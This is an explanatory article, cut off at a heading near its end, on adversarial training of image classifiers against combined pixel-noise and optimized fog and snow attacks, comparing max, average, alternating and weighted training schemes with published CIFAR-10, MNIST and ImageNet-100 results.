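# Adversarial training against unions of weather-like and norm-bounded attacks

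## What are norm-bounded and weather-like attacks, and why train against both?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that labels what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Most research deals with faint noise spread over the pixels. A smaller body of work deals with visible changes, such as fog or snow drawn over the scene, with details the attacker has tuned to fool the classifier.

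The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates new attacks on the current network at every training step and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. This tends to protect against the kind of attack used in training, but often against little else. Union training therefore uses two or more attack families, where a family is the full set of changes that one kind of attack may make to an image. Pixel noise and weather are an obvious pair, but few researchers have tried combining them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, called such efforts virtually non-existent, and much of the evidence comes from related combinations, such as noise paired with rotations or color shifts.

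### Pixel noise within a budget

A computer stores a color image as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The classic attack adds a second list of numbers, δ, to the image x and keeps the size of δ within a limit ε. It is called norm-bounded because that size is measured by a norm, a mathematical measure of length. Attacks commonly use one of three norms.

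The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) gives an example in which no color value changes by more than 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A person can still classify the picture, but a standard network confidently gets it wrong. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

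The norm determines what the noise can look like. If all 3,072 color values in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by 8/255, the change has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03, an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 size of about 96. If a single value changes from 0 to 1, creating one bright dot, all three sizes equal 1. The faint change across the whole image therefore fits within a tight ℓ∞ budget but exceeds an ℓ1 budget of 10, which has room for ten bright dots. Even one such dot exceeds the tight ℓ∞ budget.

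### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Finding the most damaging noise within a budget is an optimization problem. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), as described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The attacker knows the network's weights θ and its loss L, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y. For an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure is as follows.

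1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each color value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
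5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with S for the set of allowed changes and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Attacks under the other norms use the same loop with a different step and projection.

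PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst case, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound that a better attack may lower. In the same 2017 paper, PGD restarted from 100,000 random points around each of several images ended at tightly clustered losses with no outliers, which is somewhat reassuring. But in one 2023 test, DINOv2, a large network that had no adversarial training, kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 0.0% under a stronger set of attacks.

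Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change to a given image that produces the highest loss, with the weights fixed. The developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data, which is the outer minimization. In practice, the developer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each, and then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem shows that for smooth functions this update lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply strictly, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

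Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, where an ordinary network scores close to zero. Later methods have improved on these 2017 figures. The experiments also showed two ways the method can fail. A network with too little capacity assigned every image to the same class. A network trained against a one-step attack with a large budget, instead of PGD, overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

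### How the fog and snow attacks work

Weather-like attacks keep the whole scheme and change only what the attacker controls. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, introduced fog and snow of this kind. A larger team rewrote the paper in 2023, and the new version, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which keeps the old title and date, gives the general recipe. A rendering function A takes the image x and a list of parameters δ and returns the altered image A(x, δ). The attack family for a budget ε is then

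$$\{\, A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}$$

and the attacker looks for the δ in it that makes the loss on the true label as high as possible. (The 2023 text prints a minimum at this point. That would suit an attacker who steers toward a chosen wrong label, as in the 2019 experiments; with the true label it has to be a maximum.) Because A is differentiable, the gradient of the loss runs back through the renderer to δ, and PGD works on the rendering parameters just as it works on pixels. The budget limits the settings of the renderer and puts no direct limit on how far a pixel may move, so a fog budget of 0.5 and a noise budget of 8/255 are not on a common scale.

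The Fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, an old computer graphics method for drawing clouds and terrain. The algorithm fills a square grid with smoothly varying values, starting from the four corners. The diamond step sets the center of each square to the average of its corners plus a random offset. The square step does the same for the midpoint of each side, using the neighbors that already have values. The two steps repeat on smaller and smaller squares, with smaller and smaller offsets, until the grid is full. Each value sets the thickness of the haze at that spot, so the early offsets place the large patches of fog and the later ones add wisps. The attack chooses the offsets by gradient descent instead of drawing them at random as ordinary synthetic fog does, so the haze gathers where it raises the loss most.

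The Snow attack differs between versions of the paper. Kang and colleagues had the attacker set the brightness of each snowflake, and their 2020 revision gives the flakes a direction as well as an intensity. In the 2023 version, the attacker controls only intensity. The program scatters a few non-zero numbers over an array of zeros and applies a filter that spreads each one into a flake. The attacker can adjust those numbers, which changes a flake's brightness but not its position. "Snow" therefore means the older attack in results from 2019 and 2020, and the intensity-only attack in results from Kaufmann and colleagues.

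Weather-like attacks are harder to optimize than pixel noise. PGD gave a strong attack in most cases, but Kang and colleagues were not confident that it comes near the worst possible fog or snow. Published accuracies may therefore overstate robustness more for weather-like attacks than for pixel noise.

Five other attacks turn up in studies of mixed unions, and none of them draws weather:

- StAdv shifts pixels by small distances, which warps the image.
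- ReColor changes the colors of the image.
- Elastic, an adaptation of StAdv, smooths the shifts so that neighboring pixels move together.
- JPEG adds bounded noise to the compressed form of the image and then decompresses it.
- Gabor covers the image with a visible noise texture, grown from a sparse array that the attacker optimizes.

### Optimized weather and ordinary synthetic weather

Many studies test classifiers on synthetic fog that nobody has tuned against the model. The best-known benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog and snow, at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. For the fog corruption, each image gets its own random fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich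 score a classifier on its average accuracy over such corruptions and contrast this with adversarial robustness, which is worst-case accuracy within a perturbation budget.

Xu and colleagues moved further from the adversarial setting by using fixed weather rendering. Two preset numbers define their test fog and one defines their snow, and these are the same for every network. Two of their networks were trained in the ordinary way on images with the weather already added. Their table labels these networks as adversarially trained on fog and on snow, but the training objective has no inner maximum.

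Optimizing an attack's parameters lowers accuracy far more than choosing them at random. Kaufmann and colleagues ran eight of their attacks, including Snow, on a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network. The network averaged 55.2% accuracy with random parameters and 1.6% with optimized ones. In a separate test of Snow alone on 1,000 images, accuracy was 75.2% with no snow, 74.8% with random flakes, and 3.1% with optimized flakes.

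The same defense can even appear harmful in one kind of test and helpful in the other. Adversarial training on ℓ2 noise lowered the ResNet-50's average under the random versions from 55.2% to 43.2%, but raised its average under the optimized ones from 1.6% to 13.9%. Someone who tested only with random parameters would conclude that the training was harmful. A good score on preset fog, like those Xu and colleagues report, is therefore evidence of robustness to that preset, but little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can adjust the fog.

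### Why a defender may want one model for both

A small ℓ∞ budget cannot cover fog. If white haze at half strength covers a dark pixel with a value of 30 out of 255, the value rises to about 142. That change of 112 is fourteen times a budget of 8, and one such pixel is enough to put the image outside the allowed set. Widening the budget to include fog would not solve the problem. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can move every value by more than half of its range can turn any image into a uniform gray, which no classifier could label, and the foggy pixel has already moved by 44% of the range. Fog also does not cover noise, because a renderer that produces smooth haze cannot set each pixel independently. Neither family contains the other, and training on one leaves most of the other uncovered.

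Yet weather this strong doesn't necessarily hide what an image shows. Kaufmann and colleagues found that human raters picked the right label for 90.0% of images under optimized Snow, compared with 95.4% of clean images. A classifier that mislabels nearly all of the snowy images is making mistakes that people mostly avoid.

Attackers also change their methods. Kaufmann and colleagues cite online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. A developer who has defended against pixel noise should expect somebody to try a visible change next, and OpenAI warned in 2019 that testing against one type of distortion can give a false sense of security. Being visible may even help an attack if people mistake it for something natural. In *fakeWeather*, Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues (2022) designed masks that imitate rain, snow and hail on a camera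 lens. People see the marks but take them for real weather, which the researchers consider especially dangerous for driverless vehicles.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, caution that an ensemble of one network trained against noise and another trained against fog may resist neither attack. Under fog, the noise-trained network can be wrong with enough confidence to outweigh the fog-trained one, and under noise the reverse can happen. Any component that chooses between the two networks is another target for attack. Union training directly trains the whole system to resist both attacks.

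One weakness in the argument for including weather-like attacks is that nobody can set the brightness of real snowflakes one by one. Optimized fog and snow assume an attacker who knows the network's weights and can edit the digital image. Such an attacker could use pixel noise instead, at least until the developer has defended against it. Random renderings or real photographs are a better test for a developer who worries only about natural weather, and the ResNet-50 figures suggest that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on them.

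### Union accuracy and average accuracy

With more than one family in play, "accuracy under attack" becomes ambiguous. Tramèr and Boneh define two measures, stated here as accuracies where they use error rates. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the network classifies image i correctly under the attack from family k, and 0 if it does not. For N images and n families:

$$\text{union accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_k c_{ik} \qquad \text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} c_{ik}$$

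An image counts toward union accuracy only if the network gets it right under every family's attack. Suppose two networks, A and B, face pixel noise and fog on the same ten images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, A and B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Fog, A | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fog, B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |

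Both networks score 60% under noise and 70% under fog, so both average 65%. But A classifies only images 4, 5 and 6 correctly under both attacks, a union accuracy of 30%, while B classifies images 1 to 6 correctly under both, a union accuracy of 60%. An attacker who can choose noise or fog for each image therefore fools A on seven images and B on four.

For this reason, Tramèr and Boneh consider the union measure more natural for security, and they use the average to show how gaining robustness to one family can reduce robustness to another. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the worst family, so some published averages are less reassuring than they look. The ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 noise averaged 13.9% over eight attacks but scored 0.3% under one that overlays colored shapes on the image, so its union accuracy over the eight is at most 0.3%.

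## How does training against several attack families at once work?

Ordinary adversarial training attacks each image in one way and trains the network on the result. With several attack families, each image can have noisy, foggy and snowy versions, and the developer has to decide which ones the network trains on and how much each one counts. Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two standard methods, max training and average training, in 2019.

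### Max, average and alternating training

Number the families from 1 to n. Let $S_k$ be the changes that family k allows and $A_k(x,\delta)$ the attacked image. For pixel noise $A_k(x,\delta)$ is simply x + δ, and for fog or snow $A_k$ is the renderer. Max training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low under the most damaging family for each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{k} \max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, A_k(x,\delta), y) \right]$$

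Average training replaces the maximum over families with a mean:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S_k} L(\theta, A_k(x,\delta), y) \right]$$

Alternating training uses a single family $k_t$ for the batch at step t, so the update at that step works on

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S_{k_t}} L(\theta, A_{k_t}(x,\delta), y) \right]$$

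Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, draw the attack family $k_t$ uniformly at random. In expectation, the objective equals that of average training. Alternating training has noisier updates, but it runs one attack per image instead of $n$.

One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Attack the images, holding the current weights fixed. For max and average training, run every family's attack on every image. For alternating training, pick one family and run only its attack.
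3. Choose the attacked images to train on. Max training keeps the version of each image with the highest loss. Average training keeps all n versions. Alternating training keeps the only version it has made.
4. Average the loss over the chosen images and update the weights to lower it.

Max training aims to reduce the union error (1 minus union accuracy), because the attack with the highest loss is usually the one most likely to fool the network. Average training aims to reduce the mean error (1 minus average accuracy). Both methods minimize the loss instead of the error rate itself, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient.

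### An example with three images

Suppose a batch holds three images and the families are ℓ∞ noise, fog and snow. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A loss of 0.69 therefore means a probability of 50%, a loss of 1.2 means 30%, and a loss of 2.1 means 12%. These are made-up losses after each attack:

| Image | ℓ∞ noise | Fog | Snow | Max training uses |
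|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | noisy cat |
| Truck | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | foggy truck |
| Ship | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | noisy ship |
| Mean | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.87 | |

Max training updates the weights on three images, with a mean loss of 1.70. Average training uses all nine, with a mean loss of 1.04. If alternating training draws snow, it uses the snowy cat, truck and ship and leaves noise and fog for later batches.

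Snow never has the highest loss here, so with max training the network learns nothing from the snowy images, even though the program has already used compute to make them. Yet the network gives the snowy truck's correct label a probability of only 30% and may well misclassify it.

This neglect can be temporary. Training on the foggy truck lowers its loss under fog, and if that loss falls below the loss under snow, snow becomes the truck's worst case and the network trains on the snowy truck. Once the highest of an image's three losses is below 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half under all three attacks, so it classifies the image correctly every time.

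The argument fails when the attack used in training is weak. Suppose a better snow attack would raise the ship's loss to 1.9, but the snow PGD finds raises it only to 0.8. Max training then picks the noisy ship, and the network stays vulnerable to the worst snow. This is a risk with weather because nobody knows how close PGD comes to the worst fog or snow. Average training would at least use the snow that PGD found.

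### What the three schemes produce

Some measured results follow the objectives closely. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports accuracies (in percent) for CIFAR-10 networks trained against a mixed union of ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, StAdv and ReColor, with no weather attacks. The last column is the mean of the four single-family accuracies.

| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union | Average |
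|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Average | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| Alternating (random) | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 | 23.4 |

In these results from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), max training had the best union accuracy, and average training had a slightly higher mean accuracy. Max training was twice as accurate as average training under StAdv, the family on which average training did worst, but 14 points less accurate under ℓ∞ noise. Alternating training failed almost completely on StAdv, although a network trained on StAdv alone reached 53.9%.

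That failure does not occur in every experiment. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports union accuracies against ℓ2 noise and StAdv of 75.6% with max training, 73.7% with average training and 73.6% with random alternation. This may be partly because only two attack families share the batches, compared with four in the 2020 experiment.

Max training also outperformed average training when the union included weather, though only with fixed weather renderings. Xu and colleagues trained networks on ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise, fog and snow, and the max-trained network did better than the average-trained one on every test, including clean images.

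In addition to alternation, Madaan and colleagues used a second network that generates extra noise for each image, and a penalty whenever the classifier's outputs differ between the clean, attacked and noisy versions. *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (2023) describes the second network's additional parameters as a drawback.

### Multi steepest descent

Max training runs a separate PGD attack for each norm and compares only the end results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead combined the norms within one attack, which they call multi steepest descent (MSD). It keeps a single pixel change δ, starts it at zero and repeats three operations:

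1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current δ.
2. For each norm p, take the step $v_p$ that raises the loss fastest for its size in that norm, and project the result back into that norm's budget. This gives one candidate per norm.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss as the new δ.

In symbols, with $\Pi_p$ for the projection into the budget of norm p:

$$\delta_p^{t+1} = \Pi_p\left(\delta^t + v_p(\delta^t)\right), \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}} L(\theta, x + \delta_p^{t+1}, y)$$

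The ℓ∞ step moves every color value by the same small amount, up or down. The ℓ2 step moves each value in proportion to its gradient. The pure ℓ1 step moves only the value with the largest gradient, which is slow, so Maini and colleagues moved between 5 and 20 values at a time. An attack may begin with faint noise all over the image and switch to a few strong dots when those raise the loss more. The final δ always fits the budget of the norm chosen last, so it is within the union.

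Switching between norms works because all three measure the same list of pixel changes, so an ℓ∞ step can start from the result of an ℓ2 step.

Fog and pixel noise share no such list. Fog's parameters are the random offsets of the diamond-square algorithm, and it makes no sense to add an offset for a patch of haze to a change in one pixel's red value.

Recording the fog as the pixel changes it causes doesn't get around this, because an ℓ∞ candidate with a budget of 8 then has to cut every larger change back to 8, which erases nearly all of the fog. Going from noise to fog is no easier. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 the projection is one line of arithmetic (clip each value, or shrink the whole list), but no comparable formula gives the foggy image nearest to a noisy one. Finding it would take a separate search over the offsets at every iteration. The same is true of snow, where the parameters set the flakes.

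Xu and colleagues therefore left MSD out of their weather comparison, calling it incompatible. Max and average training don't have this problem because they need only an attacked image and its loss from each family. A developer could also use MSD for the norm-bounded attacks and then include its result in max training as one family alongside fog and snow, though Xu and colleagues did not try this.

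### Unbalanced results under max and average training

Maini and colleagues developed MSD because max and average training often protected well against one norm and badly against another. They compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The accuracies are in percent:

| Tested on | MNIST, max | MNIST, average | MNIST, MSD | CIFAR-10, max | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, MSD |
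|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 81.0 | 84.6 | 81.1 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 51.0 | 65.2 | 62.7 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 61.9 | 60.1 | 67.9 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 52.6 | 39.2 | 65.0 | 39.4 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Union | 42.1 | 34.9 | 58.4 | 34.9 | 40.6 | 47.0 |

Average training was weak against ℓ1 attacks on MNIST, and max training was weak against them on CIFAR-10. Max training directly targets robustness to the union of attacks, yet it ranked last on union robustness on CIFAR-10. With exact attacks and perfect optimization, it could not rank last on the training data, so the practical procedure must fall well short of the objective.

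These figures also make max and average training look better than they would have without manual adjustments. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues trained both with an ℓ1 budget of 12, although they tested at 10, and they stopped max training after four epochs (passes through the training data) because it was drifting toward ℓ∞ robustness. On CIFAR-10, they cut the ℓ2 training budget from 0.5 to 0.3. Only 10% of the settings they tried for max training on MNIST gave a union accuracy above 40%, and average training was even more sensitive to the choice of settings. About 40% of the MSD settings gave a union accuracy above 50%.

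Much of the trouble on MNIST came from gradient masking, in which a network's loss is so flat around an image that PGD has no useful gradient to follow, even though small changes to the image would still cause errors. Nearly all of the networks in the search kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient-based attacks. Most of the drop in accuracy came from an attack that uses no gradients.

Tramèr and Boneh had traced the cause in 2019. Most MNIST pixels are black, and a network trained against ℓ∞ noise learns to ignore values below a threshold. An ℓ1 attack can push a pixel past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. Their ℓ∞-trained network had a lower training loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than networks trained on those attacks. Such a misleadingly low loss would lead max training to neglect the attack family.

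MSD's advantage over max training was much smaller in a later experiment. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, used the same type of network and the same three budgets on CIFAR-10. They also stopped training early and kept a running average of the weights, which smoothed out large swings in accuracy between epochs. With both techniques, union accuracy was 47.0% for MSD, 46.1% for max training, 43.3% for average training and 43.1% for random alternation.

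Maini and colleagues used a wider range of test attacks, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Their max-trained network scored 39.5% under ℓ1 PGD alone, while the one from Xiao and colleagues scored 52.6% under ℓ1 attacks. Unstable training may therefore explain much of max training's poor performance in 2020. The 2022 union figures should be treated with some caution because one of them is impossible. A network trained only on ℓ∞ noise is listed with a union accuracy of 40.1%, which is higher than its 17.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

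### Learned weights

Between training on the worst family alone and giving all families equal shares, there is room for unequal weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, let the attacker choose the weights along with the attacks. If $F_k$ is the loss under family k, the attacker picks weights $w_k$ that are at least zero and add up to 1 so as to maximize

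$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k F_k - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(w_k - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

Without the second term, the attacker would always put all the weight on the family with the highest loss, which is max training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that max training is unstable and generalizes less well to the other families. The second term penalizes unequal weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The scheme approaches max training as γ goes to zero and average training as γ goes to infinity.

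The truck in the example has losses of 0.5 under noise, 1.6 under fog and 1.2 under snow. With γ = 4, the best weights are 0.18, 0.46 and 0.36. With γ = 1 they are 0, 0.70 and 0.30, and with γ at 0.4 or below, fog gets all the weight. A moderate γ thus lets the snowy truck influence training, whereas pure max training would give it no weight.

The measured benefit of learning the weights is small. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise. Replacing equal weights with learned ones raised accuracy under the stronger of the two attacks from 72.2% to 73.4% on a simple network and from 84.3% to 84.8% on a convolutional one. The weights behaved as intended in that the weight on ℓ2 noise rose when the researchers raised the ℓ2 budget.

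### Weights based on smoothness

Xiao and colleagues derive a different weighting from the smoothness of each family's loss, meaning how gradually its gradient changes as the network's weights change. A constant $\beta_p$ bounds that rate of change for family p. In their analysis, the largest safe training step size is $1/\beta_p$, so a larger $\beta_p$ requires shorter steps.

For linear regression, the worst-case loss can be calculated exactly, and its gradient jumps in different places depending on the norm. With ℓ∞ noise it jumps wherever a weight is zero, with ℓ1 noise where the largest weights are equal in size, and with ℓ2 noise only where all weights are zero. The combined loss can have all of these jumps, which may help explain why accuracy swings so much during union training.

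Their stability analysis asks how much the trained model would change if one training image were different. A stable method cannot depend heavily on single images, which limits how much worse it does on new data. For average training with T steps of size α on N images, Xiao and colleagues bound two errors:

$$\text{generalization error} \le \frac{2G^2T\alpha}{N}, \qquad \text{optimization error} \le \frac{D^2 + G^2T\alpha^2}{2T\alpha}$$

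G is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change, and D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The first error is the gap between training and test loss, which grows with longer training. The second is the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest possible training loss, which is large when the steps are too few or too small.

A single step size for all families can be at most 1 divided by the mean of the $\beta_p$. If each family has its own step size, the average step can be as large as the mean of the $1/\beta_p$, which is never below that limit. For constants of 1, 2 and 6, the limit rises from 0.33 to 0.56. Longer steps help most in short runs, and adversarial training should be short because networks eventually overfit to the attacked training images. But unequal steps introduce a bias, because they no longer minimize the plain average. The proofs also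 assume a loss that is convex in the weights, so for neural networks they motivate the method but don't guarantee that it works.

In practice nobody knows the $\beta_p$. Xiao and colleagues estimate them from the losses, assuming that each family's loss could in principle reach zero and that a higher current loss indicates a larger constant. With $L_p$ for the current mean loss under family p and $\bar{L}$ for the mean over all families, the step size is

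$$\alpha_p = \alpha \cdot \frac{\bar{L}}{L_p}$$

In the example, noise has a mean loss of 1.33, fog 0.93 and snow 0.87, so their steps are multiplied by 0.78, 1.12 and 1.20. Snow, which max training ignores, now gets the largest multiplier. Dividing a gradient by its loss gives the gradient of the loss's logarithm, so training favors relative improvement in each family's loss, and a family cannot dominate simply because its losses are larger.

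Wang, Zhang and colleagues do the opposite, giving more weight to families with higher losses. They do this to raise worst-case accuracy, while Xiao and colleagues mainly wanted to raise average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues' rule raised average accuracy from 56.9% under plain average training to 59.2%, and accuracy improved under all three norms. Union accuracy was 46.1%, about the same as for max training. The rule needs only a loss from each family, so it would also work for fog and snow, but Xiao and colleagues tested it only on the three norms.

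### Schemes of 2025 and 2026

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, extended the comparison to 21 attacks, including optimized fog and snow and all three norms. They used these attacks to retrain networks that already resisted one norm. They point out that losses can differ so much in scale between attacks that a few attacks dominate a plain average of the losses. Their method, a form of alternating training, therefore uses logarithms of the losses, and it picks the attack for each batch by how much recent training on that attack has helped.

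The tests also included PCGrad and E-AT. PCGrad computes a gradient for every attack and adjusts those that point in conflicting directions before combining them. E-AT alternates between attacks but more often picks those under which the network's accuracy is low. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, as a weighted average over the 21 attacks. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

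| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 33.5 | 40.2 |
| Alternating, random | 51.4 | 55.9 |
| Alternating, fixed order | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| E-AT | 51.5 | 56.3 |
| Average | 51.5 | 56.3 |
| PCGrad | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues' method | 51.8 | 57.8 |

Random alternation matches average training almost exactly on CIFAR-10 and shows no sign of the collapse seen in the 2020 experiment. Starting from a network that is already robust may help. A fixed order did worse on SVHN, and Wang, Wei and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to the sequence. They did not test max training or report union accuracy, so their results cannot show which scheme is best against an attacker who picks the worst of the 21 attacks for each image.

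All six schemes improved greatly on the original CIFAR-10 network, but they scored within one point of each other. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains so far from multi-attack training, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles as limited.

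## How are the strengths of different attack families made comparable?

Every method of union training requires the developer to choose a budget for each attack family. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 is measured on the 0-to-255 color scale. In the 2020 version of the fog attack, a budget of 2048 sets the overall strength of the haze in the renderer's own units, and the budget does not affect the range of the parameters that the attacker optimizes. No formula converts between these two units.

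Increasing the two budgets by the same factor also affects accuracy differently. Kang and colleagues trained networks against one attack at a time on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, and tested them under the same attack. Quadrupling the noise budget from 8 to 32 lowered the best accuracy from 66.9% to 12.9%, while quadrupling the fog budget from 2048 to 8192 lowered it only from 68.4% to 64.7%.

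Poorly matched strengths harm max training the most. If the fog is weak and the noise is strong, the noisy version of nearly every image has the higher loss, so the network rarely trains on fog. Average training uses both versions, but very weak fog leaves an image almost clean, so the network learns little from it. Learned weights also depend on the budgets, as in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), where the weight on ℓ2 noise grows with its budget.

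### Calibration by adversarial training accuracy

Measuring an attack's strength by how far it lowers an ordinary network's accuracy cannot separate a strong attack from a much stronger one, because strong optimized attacks bring that accuracy close to zero. Kang and colleagues also noticed that many attacks look faint against an ordinary network, because a slight change is enough to fool it. The same noise budget of 32 produces far more visible distortion when the target has trained on strong noise.

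They therefore measured how well a network can resist an attack after training on that same attack. The adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy that any adversarially trained network of a fixed architecture reaches under attack A at budget ε. The architecture is ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100 and the smaller ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10. A low ATA means a strong attack, whatever units its budget is measured in.

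1. Start with a budget so small that a network trained on the attack is about as accurate under it as an ordinary network is on clean images.
2. Double the budget repeatedly, training a new network each time, until accuracy under attack drops below 25% or people can no longer recognize the images. (For CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes, the threshold is 40%.)
3. Test the networks at every budget and record the best accuracy at each as the ATA.
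4. For ℓ∞ noise, use the budgets 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. For every other family, choose the six budgets whose ATA values lie closest to those six, judged by the sum of the absolute differences.

In training, each attack used a random strength between zero and a maximum, so the best network for a given test budget had usually trained with a maximum larger than that budget. All the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under untargeted attacks.

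These are the ImageNet-100 results for four families, with the ATA in percent and the budget in brackets:

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 84.6 (1) | 82.1 (2) | 76.2 (4) | 66.9 (8) | 40.1 (16) | 12.9 (32) |
| ℓ2 noise | 85.0 (150) | 83.5 (300) | 79.6 (600) | 72.6 (1200) | 59.1 (2400) | 19.9 (4800) |
| Fog | 85.8 (128) | 83.8 (256) | 79.0 (512) | 68.4 (2048) | 67.9 (4096) | 64.7 (8192) |
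| Snow | 84.0 (0.0625) | 81.1 (0.125) | 77.7 (0.25) | 65.6 (2) | 59.5 (4) | 41.2 (8) |

By this measure, fog at 2048, snow at 2 and ℓ∞ noise at 8 are about equally hard to resist. A developer who wants to combine the three could reasonably start with these strengths. But equal ATA values do not guarantee equal losses during union training, because each value comes from a network trained against only one attack.

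The fog and ℓ∞ budgets are poorly matched at the strong end. The first four ATA values for fog lie within 3 points of the ℓ∞ values, but the last two are 28 and 52 points higher. A network trained on the strongest fog classifies almost two-thirds of the foggy images correctly, while one trained on the strongest ℓ∞ noise classifies about one in eight noisy images correctly. Every fog budget in the table gives a higher ATA than ℓ∞ noise at 16, which gives 40.1%. Snow at 8 comes close to that noise level, with an ATA of 41.2%.

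Fog may be easier to learn, since its haze is smooth and always comes from the same algorithm. The attack may also be too weak, in which case a better optimizer than PGD would lower the fog values considerably. The calibration can't show which explanation is right, because it measures the attack as implemented.

### UAR and mUAR

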